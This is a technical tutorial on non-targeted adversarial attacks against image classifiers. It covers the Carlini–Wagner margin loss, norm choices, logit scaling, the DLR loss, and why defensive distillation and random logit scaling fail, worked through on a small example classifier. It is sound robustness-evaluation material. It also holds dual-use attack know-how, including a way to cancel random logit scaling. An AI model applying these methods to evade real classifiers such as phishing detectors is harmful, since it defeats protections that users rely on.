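# Non-targeted adversarial attacks with a margin loss and a norm penalty

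## What the attack looks for, and the terms it uses

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images, into a fixed list of classes. A non-targeted adversarial attack starts from an input that the classifier labels correctly and searches for the smallest change that makes the label wrong. "Non-targeted" means that any wrong label will do.

The altered input is called an adversarial example, a term Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, had classified correctly, and made changes too faint to notice. AlexNet then labelled every altered picture they showed as an ostrich. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by work on fooling linear spam filters. It also credits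 Biggio and colleagues with finding a gradient-based attack in 2013, independently of Szegedy's group. The standard form of the attack comes from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, released as a preprint in 2016 and published in 2017.

### Classifiers, logits and gradients

A classifier takes a greyscale image as a list of pixel intensities, which here always range from 0 to 1. It computes one number for each class, called the class's logit or score, and outputs the class with the highest logit. Z_i(x) is the logit of class i on input x.

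Logits can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, uses the example of logits 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. Softmax never changes the order of the classes, so the predicted class is always the one with the largest logit.

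The running example is a classifier small enough to check by hand. It takes four pixels as input and has three classes, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the bias. The input x has all four pixels at 0.5, and its true class is A.

| Class | Weights on pixels 1 to 4 | Bias | Logit at x | Probability at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 4, 2, 2, 10 | −6 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
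| B | 0, 0, 0, 9 | −2.5 | 2.0 | 0.22 |
| C | 4, 2, 2, 0 | −2.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

The score gap is the true class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. If the true class A has a logit 1.0 above B's and 1.2 above C's, the score gap is 1.0. The classifier is right while the gap is positive, and the attack has succeeded once it turns negative.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per pixel, each showing how fast some quantity changes as that pixel changes. The gradient of A's lead over B is (4, 2, 2, 1), the difference between their rows of weights. Lowering pixel 1 by 0.1 therefore cuts that lead by 0.4, while lowering pixel 4 by the same amount cuts it by only 0.1. A's lead over C has gradient (0, 0, 0, 10), so only pixel 4 affects it. The slopes in this classifier are the same for every input. A neural network stacks many layers of weighted sums with non-linear functions between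 them, so its slopes vary from input to input, and an attack has to recompute them after each step.

The simplification is reasonable because linear classifiers have adversarial examples too. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) makes this point against the common view that the problem is specific to deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues measured the average change per pixel (a root mean square) that reduced a model's accuracy on images of handwritten digits to zero. It was 0.062 for one linear classifier, and 0.058 and 0.065 for two small neural networks. Random noise of size 0.1, larger than any of these changes, caused no errors in the two networks. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size, and the gradient gives that direction.

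The attacker needs access to the model's internals to compute gradients. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has complete access to the model, including its architecture and parameters. A black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box access is a strong assumption, but Carlini and Wagner defend it as realistic because an attacker with only black-box access can train a substitute model, attack it, and often fool the original with the same adversarial examples.

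### The problem, stated exactly

Let y be the true class of x, and let δ, the perturbation, be the list of changes that the attack adds to the pixels. The attack looks for the δ that solves

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to: the predicted class of x+δ is not y, and every pixel of x+δ lies in [0,1].

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, state the problem the same way. The second condition, called the box constraint, keeps the result a valid image, with no pixel darker than black or brighter than white. If the classifier already gets x wrong, the answer is δ = 0.

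The symbol ‖δ‖ stands for the size of the perturbation δ, which is commonly measured in one of four ways. An example of a perturbation is δ = (−0.3, 0, −0.4, 0).

- L0 is the number of pixels that change. Here it is 2.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7.
- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5.
- L-infinity is the largest single change, 0.4.

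Researchers call all four "norms", though L0 is not strictly a norm. Their values depend on the pixel scale. Changing one greyscale pixel from white to black is an L2 change of 1 on the [0,1] scale and 255 on the scale that image files use. Two published distances are therefore comparable only if they use the same scale.

This δ fools the example classifier. It moves the input to (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5), where the logits are 1.0 for A, 2.0 for B and −0.2 for C. The score gap falls from 1.0 to −1.0, so the classifier outputs B.

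### From a constraint to an objective

The obvious tool for this search is gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of some quantity and moves the input a small step in the direction that lowers it. However, gradient descent can't use the predicted class directly, because the class changes only in jumps. In the example, as pixel 1 is lowered from 0.5, the predicted class stays A until the pixel falls below 0.25, then becomes B. The label's slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so at the starting point the gradient gives no direction in which to move the input.

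Chan (2020), in *Lecture 35 Max-Loss Attacks and Regularized Attacks*, restates the same difficulty by moving the condition into the quantity to minimise, as an added term that is 0 when the classifier is wrong and infinite when it is right. This leaves the problem unchanged, and the infinite term doesn't show which direction to change the input. Chan describes Carlini and Wagner's attack as a soft version of this, which replaces the infinite term with a finite one that varies gradually.

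That term is built on the score gap. Over the stretch in which pixel 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.3 and the label does not move, the gap shrinks steadily from 1.0 to 0.2, so it registers progress that the label hides. The finished objective is

minimise ‖δ‖ + c · max( Z_y(x+δ) − max over i≠y of Z_i(x+δ), −κ ), with every pixel of x+δ in [0,1].

The first term is the size of the perturbation in the attacker's chosen norm, and the L2 version of the attack usually squares this size. The outer maximum is the margin loss, which is the score gap at the altered input with a lower limit set by the threshold κ. This threshold is measured in logits and is zero or more. Once the best wrong class leads the true class by κ, a larger lead no longer lowers the loss. The penalty weight c is a positive constant that sets how much the margin loss counts relative to the size of the perturbation, and an attack usually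 has to search for a good value. The loss uses logits instead of probabilities because softmax can make the gradients vanishingly small around a confidently classified input.

In the example, with the L2 norm, c = 1 and κ = 0, the unaltered input scores 0 for size and 1.0 for the gap, a total of 1.0. The perturbation above scores 0.5 for size and 0 for the gap, because the classifier is already wrong and the floor at zero applies. Shrinking that perturbation to 60 per cent of its length, (−0.18, 0, −0.24, 0), leaves a gap of −0.2, so the attack still succeeds and the total drops to 0.3.

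### Where the objective came from

Szegedy and colleagues had already replaced the constraint with a penalty. They picked a target class and minimised c times the size of the perturbation plus a loss for that class, within the box. The loss was the kind that networks train on, typically cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the class. They solved the problem with a version of L-BFGS, an off-the-shelf optimiser, that respects box constraints. For a convex loss, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, the method would find the exact answer. Neural network losses are not convex, so it finds an approximation, as the paper acknowledges.

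Carlini and Wagner kept Szegedy's sum of perturbation size and loss, but they replaced cross-entropy with a difference of logits and moved c from the size to the loss. A large c therefore favours misclassification in their version, whereas it favours small perturbations in Szegedy's.

Carlini and Wagner also wrote their attack for the targeted case only, in which the attacker chooses a wrong class t. Their loss is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, with the same floor at −κ. The non-targeted objective instead uses the logit of the true class minus the highest logit among the other classes. Carlini and Wagner set that version aside in a footnote, as more efficient but often less accurate than running a targeted attack on every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Their published distances and success rates are therefore for targeted attacks, not for the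 objective above. The most comparable results in the paper are for what they call the best case, in which they attack every wrong class (or a random sample of 100 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes) and report the one that was easiest to attack.

The choice between a targeted and a non-targeted attack depends on what counts as a failure. Any perturbation that reaches a chosen wrong class also satisfies the non-targeted condition, so the smallest non-targeted perturbation is never larger than the smallest targeted one. However, the error it causes may be less interesting. ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues point out that a non-targeted attack may only confuse the two. A non-targeted attack is still the right choice for measuring how far an input is from any error.

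### Smallest perturbation or fixed budget

The attacks described so far are minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. A fixed-budget attack instead sets a maximum size ε in advance and looks for the perturbation within that size that most worsens the classifier's score. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, moving every pixel by ε in the direction given by the gradient's sign. Projected gradient descent takes many steps and brings the perturbation back within the maximum size after each one.

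Under an L-infinity budget of 0.10, the worst an attacker can do to the example classifier is lower every pixel by 0.10. This leaves A ahead of B by 0.1 and ahead of C by 0.2, so the classifier still predicts A. With a budget of 0.12, A's lead over B becomes −0.08 and the prediction changes. A fixed-budget attack tests whether the prediction can be changed within one budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack tries to find the smallest perturbation that changes it.

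Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attacker may use perturbations up to size ε. A fixed-budget attack estimates it for one ε. A minimum-norm attack finds a distance for each input, and the share of inputs whose distance exceeds ε estimates robust accuracy for every ε at once. Scionis and colleagues found that nearly every defence changed rank when they moved ε away from the reference value of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, 17 defences shifted by at least five positions under L2.

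### Why defenders run attacks

Most people who run white-box attacks are trying to evaluate a model, and they grant the attacker full knowledge to test against the worst case, as NIST explains. Criminals seem to need less knowledge. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing detector in which 100 of 4,600 uncertain samples turned out to be adversarial, and their makers had used cropping, masking and blurring, without optimisation.

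Each successful attack gives an upper bound on the length of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. In the example, δ = (−0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) succeeds with an L2 length of 0.5, so the smallest fooling perturbation can be no longer than that, whatever method produced δ. The shortened version lowers the bound to 0.3. How close the bound is to the true minimum depends on the quality of the search.

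A failed attack does not prove that no small adversarial perturbation exists. Suppose an attack on the example could change only pixel 2. Lowering that pixel to 0, its minimum, would bring A and B to a tie, so the attack would fail, even though lowering pixel 1 by 0.3 is enough to fool the classifier. Showing that no small perturbation exists requires proving a lower bound, which Carlini and Wagner describe as sound but substantially harder to carry out.

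Carlini and Wagner's case study was defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first. Earlier attacks had succeeded 95 per cent of the time against ordinary networks but only 0.5 per cent against distilled ones, which looked like strong protection. Their attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried on the distilled networks.

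## Writing misclassification as a clipped score gap

Carlini and Wagner's targeted loss measures how far the attacker's chosen class t is from having the highest logit:

max( max over i≠t of Z_i(x+δ) − Z_t(x+δ), −κ ).

Class t has to overtake every other class, so the loss compares it with its strongest rival. In a non-targeted attack the true class y has to lose its lead, and any rival will do. Putting y in place of t gives the amount by which y falls short of winning, which the attacker now wants to increase. Reversing the sign of the difference turns it back into something to minimise, the margin loss of the previous section:

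max( Z_y(x+δ) − max over i≠y of Z_i(x+δ), −κ ).

With two classes, the targeted and non-targeted losses are identical because there is only one wrong class to aim for. With more classes, the non-targeted loss is never larger than the targeted loss. In the example classifier, the non-targeted loss at the unaltered input is 1.0, while the targeted loss for class C is 1.2.

Carlini and Wagner's paper doesn't print the non-targeted formula, but the code includes it as an option. The L0 attack script, *l0_attack.py* (Carlini, 2016), computes the non-targeted loss as max(0, gap + 0.01). The L2 script, *l2 attack*, replaces 0.01 with an adjustable constant, κ. Since max(0, gap + κ) equals max(gap, −κ) + κ, the code and the formula differ only by a constant and have the same gradient. The L0 script's copyright line is dated 2016, so it would be the earliest written form of the non-targeted loss unless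 Carlini added that branch later.

An early printed version comes from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, a black-box attack for models that reveal probabilities but not logits. Writing F_i for the probability of class i, their loss is

max( log F_y(x+δ) − max over i≠y of log F_i(x+δ), −κ ).

The logarithm recovers the logit gap exactly, although Chen and colleagues justify it as a way to stop one dominant class from swamping the rest. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the class's logit minus a term that is the same for all classes, and that term cancels in the difference. In the example, log 0.599 − log 0.220 is 1.0, the same as the gap between the logits. An attacker who sees precise probabilities therefore lacks only the gradient. ZOO estimates it by moving one pixel up and down by 0.0001 and comparing the two losses, which takes two model evaluations per pixel.

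The maximum over wrong classes is easy to get wrong in code, because the true class has to be left out. Carlini's script sets the true class's entry to −10,000 so that it is never the maximum. The library adversarial-attacks-pytorch multiplies the entry by zero instead, which works only if some wrong class has a positive logit. Subtracting 4 from every bias in the example changes no probability and no prediction, but the logits become −1.0, −2.0 and −2.2. The library's formula then picks a zero created by the masking as both the true-class score and the largest wrong-class score, so it returns a gap of 0 with no gradient, although the true gap is still 1.0. Anyone who uses such code on a model with negative logits should check the loss by hand on one input.

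### The gradient

While the gap is above −κ, the gradient of the margin loss is

gradient of Z_y − gradient of Z_j,

where j is the best wrong class at the current input. Once the gap is below −κ, the gradient is zero. (At exactly −κ the loss has a corner and the slope is undefined, so the software picks a value.) The attack therefore uses only two logits at any one moment, although j can change as the input moves.

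At the example's starting point this gradient is (4, 2, 2, 1), so the attack lowers all four pixels, pixel 1 fastest. At the altered input (0.2, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5) from the previous section, B leads A by 1.0. With κ = 0 the margin loss is flat there, so only the size term contributes a gradient, and it shrinks the perturbation until the gap returns to zero, where clipping begins. With κ = 2 the margin loss would still have gradient (4, 2, 2, 1) at the same input, and would keep pushing the perturbation towards a larger lead for B.

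### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner chose the logit gap by comparing seven losses on 1,000 random instances from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each instance they ran 20 steps of binary search over c, with 10,000 steps of Adam at each value of c. Adam is a form of gradient descent that adapts its step size to each pixel. All the attacks were targeted. The table shows results for one of the three methods they tried for keeping pixels within the box. It gives the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks, with the success rate in brackets.

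| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| 2. Gap between probabilities, clipped at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| 3. Gap between probabilities, smoothed | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| 4. 0.5 minus the target's probability, clipped at 0 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
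| 5. Logarithm of the target's probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| 6. Gap between logits, clipped at 0 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| 7. Gap between logits, smoothed | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

Losses 2, 3 and 4 look good in the right-hand column only because the mean excludes failed attacks. They fooled the network on about a fifth of the instances, presumably the easy ones. Loss 6, the margin loss with κ = 0, succeeded every time and had the shortest distances in all three columns among the losses that always succeeded.

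Carlini and Wagner say the best loss is three times better than the worst, and they name cross-entropy as the worst. Their table roughly supports the factor of three (a distance of 5.01 against 1.94 for the easiest target). It doesn't support ranking cross-entropy last, because cross-entropy always succeeded and its distances were only 25 to 29 per cent longer than those of the clipped logit gap. The printed formulas for losses 1 and 5 also seem to contain mistakes. Minimising loss 1 as written would make the target less likely, and loss 5 takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive, so it's unclear which formulas produced those two rows.

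The problem with losses 2 to 4 is that a probability barely changes with the score gap when the classifier is confident. With two classes, the slope of a class's probability p with respect to the gap is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a tie but less than a millionth at a gap of 14 logits. A small step away from the original image lowers the objective only if c times the drop in the loss exceeds the growth in the perturbation. So c must exceed 1 divided by the slope, which is very large for a confidently classified image.

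A c of that size causes problems as soon as the input has moved. Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about 2^−20 at the original images and 2^−1 at the closest adversarial examples, so a c just large enough to start the attack is around half a million times too large by the end. The attack then moves in whichever direction reduces the loss fastest, regardless of the distance from the original image. For loss 4, the average c was a million. By contrast, the target's logit changes almost linearly along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example (the correlation was above 0.9), so a single c can suit the whole path.

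Since these were targeted attacks, the table probably flatters cross-entropy. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target. When the classifier is almost certain of y, the gradient of that loss is close to the gradient of Z_y minus the gradient of Z_t, which is the gradient of the logit gap. A non-targeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the true class instead, and the gradient is then very different. The formula in Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, rearranges to

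−(sum over i≠y of F_i × (gradient of Z_y − gradient of Z_i)).

This is a sum of the directions towards all the wrong classes, each weighted by its class's probability. The weights add up to 1 − F_y. If the classifier is nearly certain of y, the weights are all close to zero and the gradient nearly vanishes.

### What the threshold does

Without a floor, the attack would keep adding distortion to gain confidence after it had succeeded. In the example with the squared L2 size, gradient descent settles where the gradients of the two terms cancel, at 2δ + c·(4, 2, 2, 1) = 0, so δ = −(c/2)·(4, 2, 2, 1), with a length of 2.5c. At c = 0.08 the length is 0.2 and the gap is exactly 0. At c = 0.16 the length doubles to 0.4 and the gap falls to −1.0. This gives B a lead, which is useless to someone looking for the smallest perturbation. With the floor at κ = 0, the attack stops at length 0.2 for both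 values of c.

A tie is not yet an error, because A and B have equal logits and a program that breaks ties in favour of the first class on its list would still output A. In practice, gradient descent ends slightly on one side of the tie or the other. Rounding the pixels to the 256 levels of an image file can also move the input back into class A. An attack with κ = 0 should therefore keep only inputs that pass a strict check on the predicted class. Carlini's L0 script gets a similar effect from the constant 0.01. It accepts a result only when the loss is below 0.0001, so a wrong class must lead by more than 0.0099.

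Raising κ makes the error more confident but requires a larger perturbation. In the example, the required length is (1 + κ)/5, so each extra logit of lead adds 0.2. Distances found with κ = 5 and κ = 0 are therefore not comparable, and only κ = 0 (or a very small value) is suitable for measuring the smallest perturbation.

The main reason to seek high-confidence adversarial examples is transfer, the tendency of examples made for one model to fool another. An input that barely crosses the first model's boundary may not cross the second's, which is in a slightly different place. Carlini and Wagner tested this by training two MNIST models on separate halves of the training data. They attacked one model with κ values from 0 to 40 and tried the resulting examples on the other. The success rate rose linearly up to κ = 20, then levelled off near 100 per cent.

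Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with a defensively distilled network as the second model. The adversarial examples from the ordinary network transferred to it too, but the transfer rate reached 100 per cent only at κ = 40. Because the attacker computes gradients only on the ordinary network, the test works even when the defended model's gradients are useless. They recommend it for this reason to anyone who proposes a defence. The values 20 and 40 are specific to those MNIST models. An attacker would have to find new values for a different model, because κ is measured in logits and logit sizes differ between models.

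### The scale of the logits

Multiplying all of a classifier's logits by a positive constant changes none of its predictions. It can nevertheless decide whether an attack works.

Suppose the example's logits are multiplied by 200, to 600, 400 and 360. The probability of B is now about 10^−87, and that of C is smaller. Both round to zero in the usual 32-bit format, whose smallest positive number is about 10^−45. These probabilities are the weights in the cross-entropy gradient above, so the gradient becomes exactly zero and gives the attack no direction. The gradient of the score gap is (800, 400, 400, 200), which has the same direction as before and is 200 times as long.

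Croce and Hein attacked a published CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, using 100 steps of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy under an L-infinity budget of 0.031. Almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little, which made the model look robust. Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) rescaled the logits of another defended model by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and the model's accuracy under the same kind of attack also changed markedly.

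Larger logits sometimes help the attacker. Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, examined a defence that gives some training images more weight than others. Multiplying the defended model's logits by 10 during the attack lowered its accuracy from the reported 53.75 per cent to 43.89 per cent. The same change weakened the attack on a model with standard adversarial training (training on adversarial examples), raising its measured accuracy from 46.73 to 52.61 per cent.

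Hitaj and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger gradients. But the attack they used takes only the sign of the gradient for each pixel, so the gradient's size shouldn't matter unless it rounds to zero. A change in the gradient's direction seems a more likely explanation. Larger logits concentrate the cross-entropy weights on the leading wrong class, while smaller ones spread them over all the wrong classes. For some models, averaging over many classes gives the attack a poor direction.

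The clipped gap avoids both problems in a minimum-norm attack, at least as far as the penalty weight is concerned. If g is the score gap and the logits are multiplied by α, the loss term becomes

c · max(αg, −κ) = cα · max(g, −κ/α).

The scaled problem is therefore the original one with penalty weight cα and threshold κ/α. When κ = 0, the threshold is the same at every scale, so an attack that searches a wide enough range of c will find a value smaller by a factor of α and return the same perturbation. For any other κ, changing c doesn't correct the change in threshold. If the example's logits are multiplied by 200, κ = 1 requires a lead of only 0.005 on the original scale, and the attack would stop at an L2 length of 0.201 instead of 0.4.

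For the same reason, a large score gap is not in itself evidence of robustness. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, compare the gap with the network's Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast its outputs can change as the input changes. In the example, no logit can move by more than 18 times the largest pixel change, where 18 is the sum of A's weights. If two logits move in opposite directions, the gap between them can shrink by at most 36 times that change. So no perturbation with an L-infinity size below 1/36, or about 0.028, can cause a misclassification. (The actual limit is 0.111, because the logits of A and B move partly together.) Multiplying the logits by 200 multiplies both the gap and the Lipschitz constant by 200, so the guarantee does not change.

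### How defensive distillation stopped earlier attacks

Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first and, as a side effect, changes the scale of the logits. Dividing every logit by a temperature T before the softmax softens the probabilities. The defender trains both networks at the same high temperature, then sets T back to 1 to deploy the second.

During training, the second network has to produce confident probabilities from logits that the softmax divides by T, so it learns logits about T times as large as usual. They stay that large when the division is removed. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of an input's logits summed to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. At that scale, the probability of every wrong class often rounds to zero, and so does the gradient. Szegedy's attack, which used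 cross-entropy, could therefore make no progress. Carlini and Wagner could fix it by dividing the logits by T before computing the loss, or by replacing cross-entropy with the logit gap.

The fast gradient sign method, however, kept failing on distilled networks even after the same division by T, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why. An earlier attack called JSMA, which changes a few pixels at a time, failed even in a version that used logits. That version selects pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the others, so a very unlikely class counts as much as the target's closest competitor. If a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's by 15, JSMA doesn't select it. Distillation makes these irrelevant differences larger. The margin loss ignores them because it uses only the highest competing logit, so its success against distillation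 doesn't come from the use of logits alone.

The designers of distillation reported that higher temperatures gave more protection. On MNIST, the success rate of the attack they used fell from 91 per cent at T = 1 to 24 per cent at T = 5 and 0.5 per cent at T = 100. Carlini and Wagner trained networks at temperatures across the same range and used their L2 attack to measure the mean distance to an adversarial example. The correlation between temperature and distance was −0.05, so raising the temperature had made the old attack fail without moving adversarial examples further away.

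Carlini and Wagner's conclusion that distillation adds almost no value is a little too strong for their own CIFAR-10 results. The mean L2 distance for the easiest target rose from 0.17 on the ordinary network to 0.36 on the distilled one, so distillation may have helped there, although the perturbations were still small. The relative increase on MNIST was smaller, from 1.36 to 1.7.

### Dividing out the scale

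A fixed-budget attack has no penalty weight to absorb the scale. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that doesn't depend on it, the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

DLR = −( Z_y − max over i≠y of Z_i ) / ( Z_(1) − Z_(3) ).

Z_(1) and Z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits, so the classifier needs at least three classes. The attack maximises DLR, which means minimising the score gap divided by Z_(1) − Z_(3). Multiplying all the logits by a constant scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant changes neither. In the example the ratio is 1.0/1.2, so DLR is −0.83, and it stays at −0.83 when the logits are multiplied by 200. DLR lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive for a misclassified one.

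The plain gap still works under ordinary rescaling because its gradient keeps its direction. Croce and Hein object that an extreme rescaling could in principle still disable it. They attacked 43 defended models under L-infinity budgets, using a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its step size automatically. The average robust accuracy was 54.00 per cent with cross-entropy, 49.46 per cent with the logit gap and 48.53 per cent with DLR, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. On individual models, the gap was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. For models trained to resist L2 perturbations, the differences between losses were marginal. DLR later became one of the losses in AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences.

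The drawback of DLR is that the attack can lower the ratio by increasing the denominator. At the example's starting point, the gradient of the ratio is (3.3, 1.7, 1.7, −6.1). The last entry is negative, so the attack raises pixel 4. This increases A's lead over B, but it increases A's lead over C ten times as fast, so the ratio falls. A single signed step of size 0.12 changes the prediction to B if it uses the gradient of the plain gap, but leaves A ahead by 0.16 if it uses the gradient of DLR. Further steps would correct the mistake here, since the gradient for pixel 4 changes sign after the first step, but an attack with few steps can waste several of them this way.

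Rescaling the score gap can make an attack succeed on fewer images. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network using the gap between the true class and a chosen wrong class, with and without rescaling. The unscaled gap succeeded on 5,219 of 10,000 test images, and the targeted form of DLR, one of the rescalings, succeeded on 5,078. Four of the other five rescalings fell between the two. The unscaled gap fooled the network on 143 images where DLR failed, while DLR fooled it on 2 where the unscaled gap failed.

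The two comparisons are compatible. Croce and Hein's 43 models include several with masked gradients, and DLR did much better than the gap on some models, while Gao and colleagues' result comes from a single network with ordinary logits. DLR is most useful as a safeguard in fixed-budget attacks on unfamiliar models, where missing a weakness matters more than the extra compute needed to run both losses. It is less useful in a minimum-norm attack that already searches over c.

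### Random scaling as a defence

A defender can also change the scale of the logits on purpose. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes multiplying them by a new random number m on each query, drawn uniformly from a range such as 0.5 to 10 or 0.5 to 1,000. Because m is positive, the predicted class never changes and the model loses no accuracy.

The defence targets black-box attacks that read the score gap from the model's outputs. Suppose a small change to the example lowers the true gap from 1.0 to 0.9. If m is 0.5 for the first query and 10 for the second, the attacker sees the gap rise from 0.5 to 9 and rejects a change that was helping. Estimating a slope is even harder. ZOO's method would compare outputs for two inputs only 0.0002 apart, so with the same two values of m it could compute a slope of about 47,500 for pixel 1, where the true slope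 is 4.

Dashtbani and colleagues tested five such attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The Square attack tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that lower the gap. Its success rate on a CIFAR-10 network fell from 100 per cent to 43 per cent with the wider range of m. NES, which estimates gradients from many queries, still succeeded 73 per cent of the time. The defence also makes the model's confidence a less reliable guide to its accuracy. The expected calibration error, which measures the average mismatch between the two, rose from 0.027 to about 0.045 with the wider range.

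They also tested the defence against an attacker who knows about it and averages several queries for each input. Averaging ten queries per step raised the Square attack's success rate only from 36 to 43 per cent with the wider range, and from 40 to 55 per cent with the narrower one. They acknowledge that an attacker with enough queries could eventually average the randomness away.

Averaging over an unknown scale takes extra queries, but the DLR formula suggests a way to avoid them. In this threat model the service returns the scaled logits themselves, so m cancels when the attacker divides the gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. With m = 0.5 the example's logits are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.9, and with m = 10 they are 30, 20 and 18, but the ratio is 0.83 both times. A black-box attacker who minimises this ratio instead of the gap would therefore see no randomness.

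A service that returns only probabilities is better protected. Differences between their logarithms would give the same ratio, but a large m makes most of the probabilities round to zero, so the ratio can no longer be recovered from them. This doesn't hinder a white-box attacker, who can compute the gap from the logits before the model multiplies them by m.

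## Choosing the norm: what kind of perturbation each one produces

The norm determines how the attack measures the size of a perturbation, so two attacks on the same image with the same loss can produce very different perturbations. One may turn a single pixel white, while the other changes every pixel too slightly to see. For a linear classifier, an exact formula gives the smallest perturbation and explains most of the difference.

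### The smallest change to a linear classifier

Let g be the true class's lead over one wrong class, and let v be the gradient of that lead. A perturbation δ changes the lead by v·δ, the sum over all pixels of the pixel's gradient times its change. To bring the lead to zero, the attack must find the smallest δ for which v·δ = −g.

Under L-infinity, only the largest single change counts. Once one pixel has moved by t, moving the others by t doesn't increase the norm, so the attack moves every pixel by t in whichever direction lowers the lead. This lowers the lead by t times the sum of the absolute slopes. Under L1, a unit of change adds the same amount to the norm at any pixel, so the attack changes only the pixel with the steepest slope. Under L2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits v·δ to the length of v times the length of δ. It reaches this limit only when δ points in the direction of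 v, so the changes are proportional to the slopes.

The three results have one form:

smallest ‖δ‖_p = g / ‖v‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, and L1 and L-infinity are duals of each other. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, by which |v·δ| is at most ‖v‖_q times ‖δ‖_p. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used this inequality to extend their L2 attack to other norms. In their general solution, the size of the change to pixel i is proportional to |v_i| raised to the power q − 1. For L-infinity the power is 0, so all pixels change by the same amount. As p approaches 1 the power grows without limit, and the change concentrates on the pixel with the largest |v_i|.

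L0 has no dual because it ignores how far a pixel moves. The most a pixel can contribute is its slope times how far it can move before it reaches 0 or 1. The attack ranks the pixels by that product and takes them from the top until the total exceeds g. Finding the fewest pixels is easy for a linear lead, but *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) notes that it is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

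The pixel limits affect the other norms too. Suppose that pixel 1 in the example classifier could fall by only 0.1. The smallest L1 perturbation that reaches B would then change pixel 1 by 0.1 and pixels 2 and 3 by a combined 0.3, for a total of 0.4 instead of 0.25.

### The example under four norms

The table applies these rules to the example classifier, where A leads B by 1.0 with slopes (4, 2, 2, 1) and leads C by 1.2 with slopes (0, 0, 0, 10). All the changes are decreases, and each brings the two classes to a tie.

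| Norm | Change towards B | Size | Change towards C | Size | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | pixel 1 by 0.25 | 1 pixel | pixel 4 by 0.12 | 1 pixel | tie |
| L1 | pixel 1 by 0.25 | 0.25 | pixel 4 by 0.12 | 0.12 | C |
| L2 | 0.16, 0.08, 0.08, 0.04 | 0.2 | pixel 4 by 0.12 | 0.12 | C |
| L-infinity | all four by 0.111 | 0.111 | pixel 4 by 0.12 | 0.12 | B |

The nearest wrong class depends on the norm. C is nearest under L2 because changing one very steep pixel is enough to reach it, but B is nearest under L-infinity because all four pixels help. DeepFool computes g / ‖v‖_q for every wrong class and moves toward the one with the smallest value. The margin loss instead uses the wrong class with the highest logit, which is B at the starting point, so the attack in the previous section arrived at an L2 length of 0.2 when 0.12 was possible.

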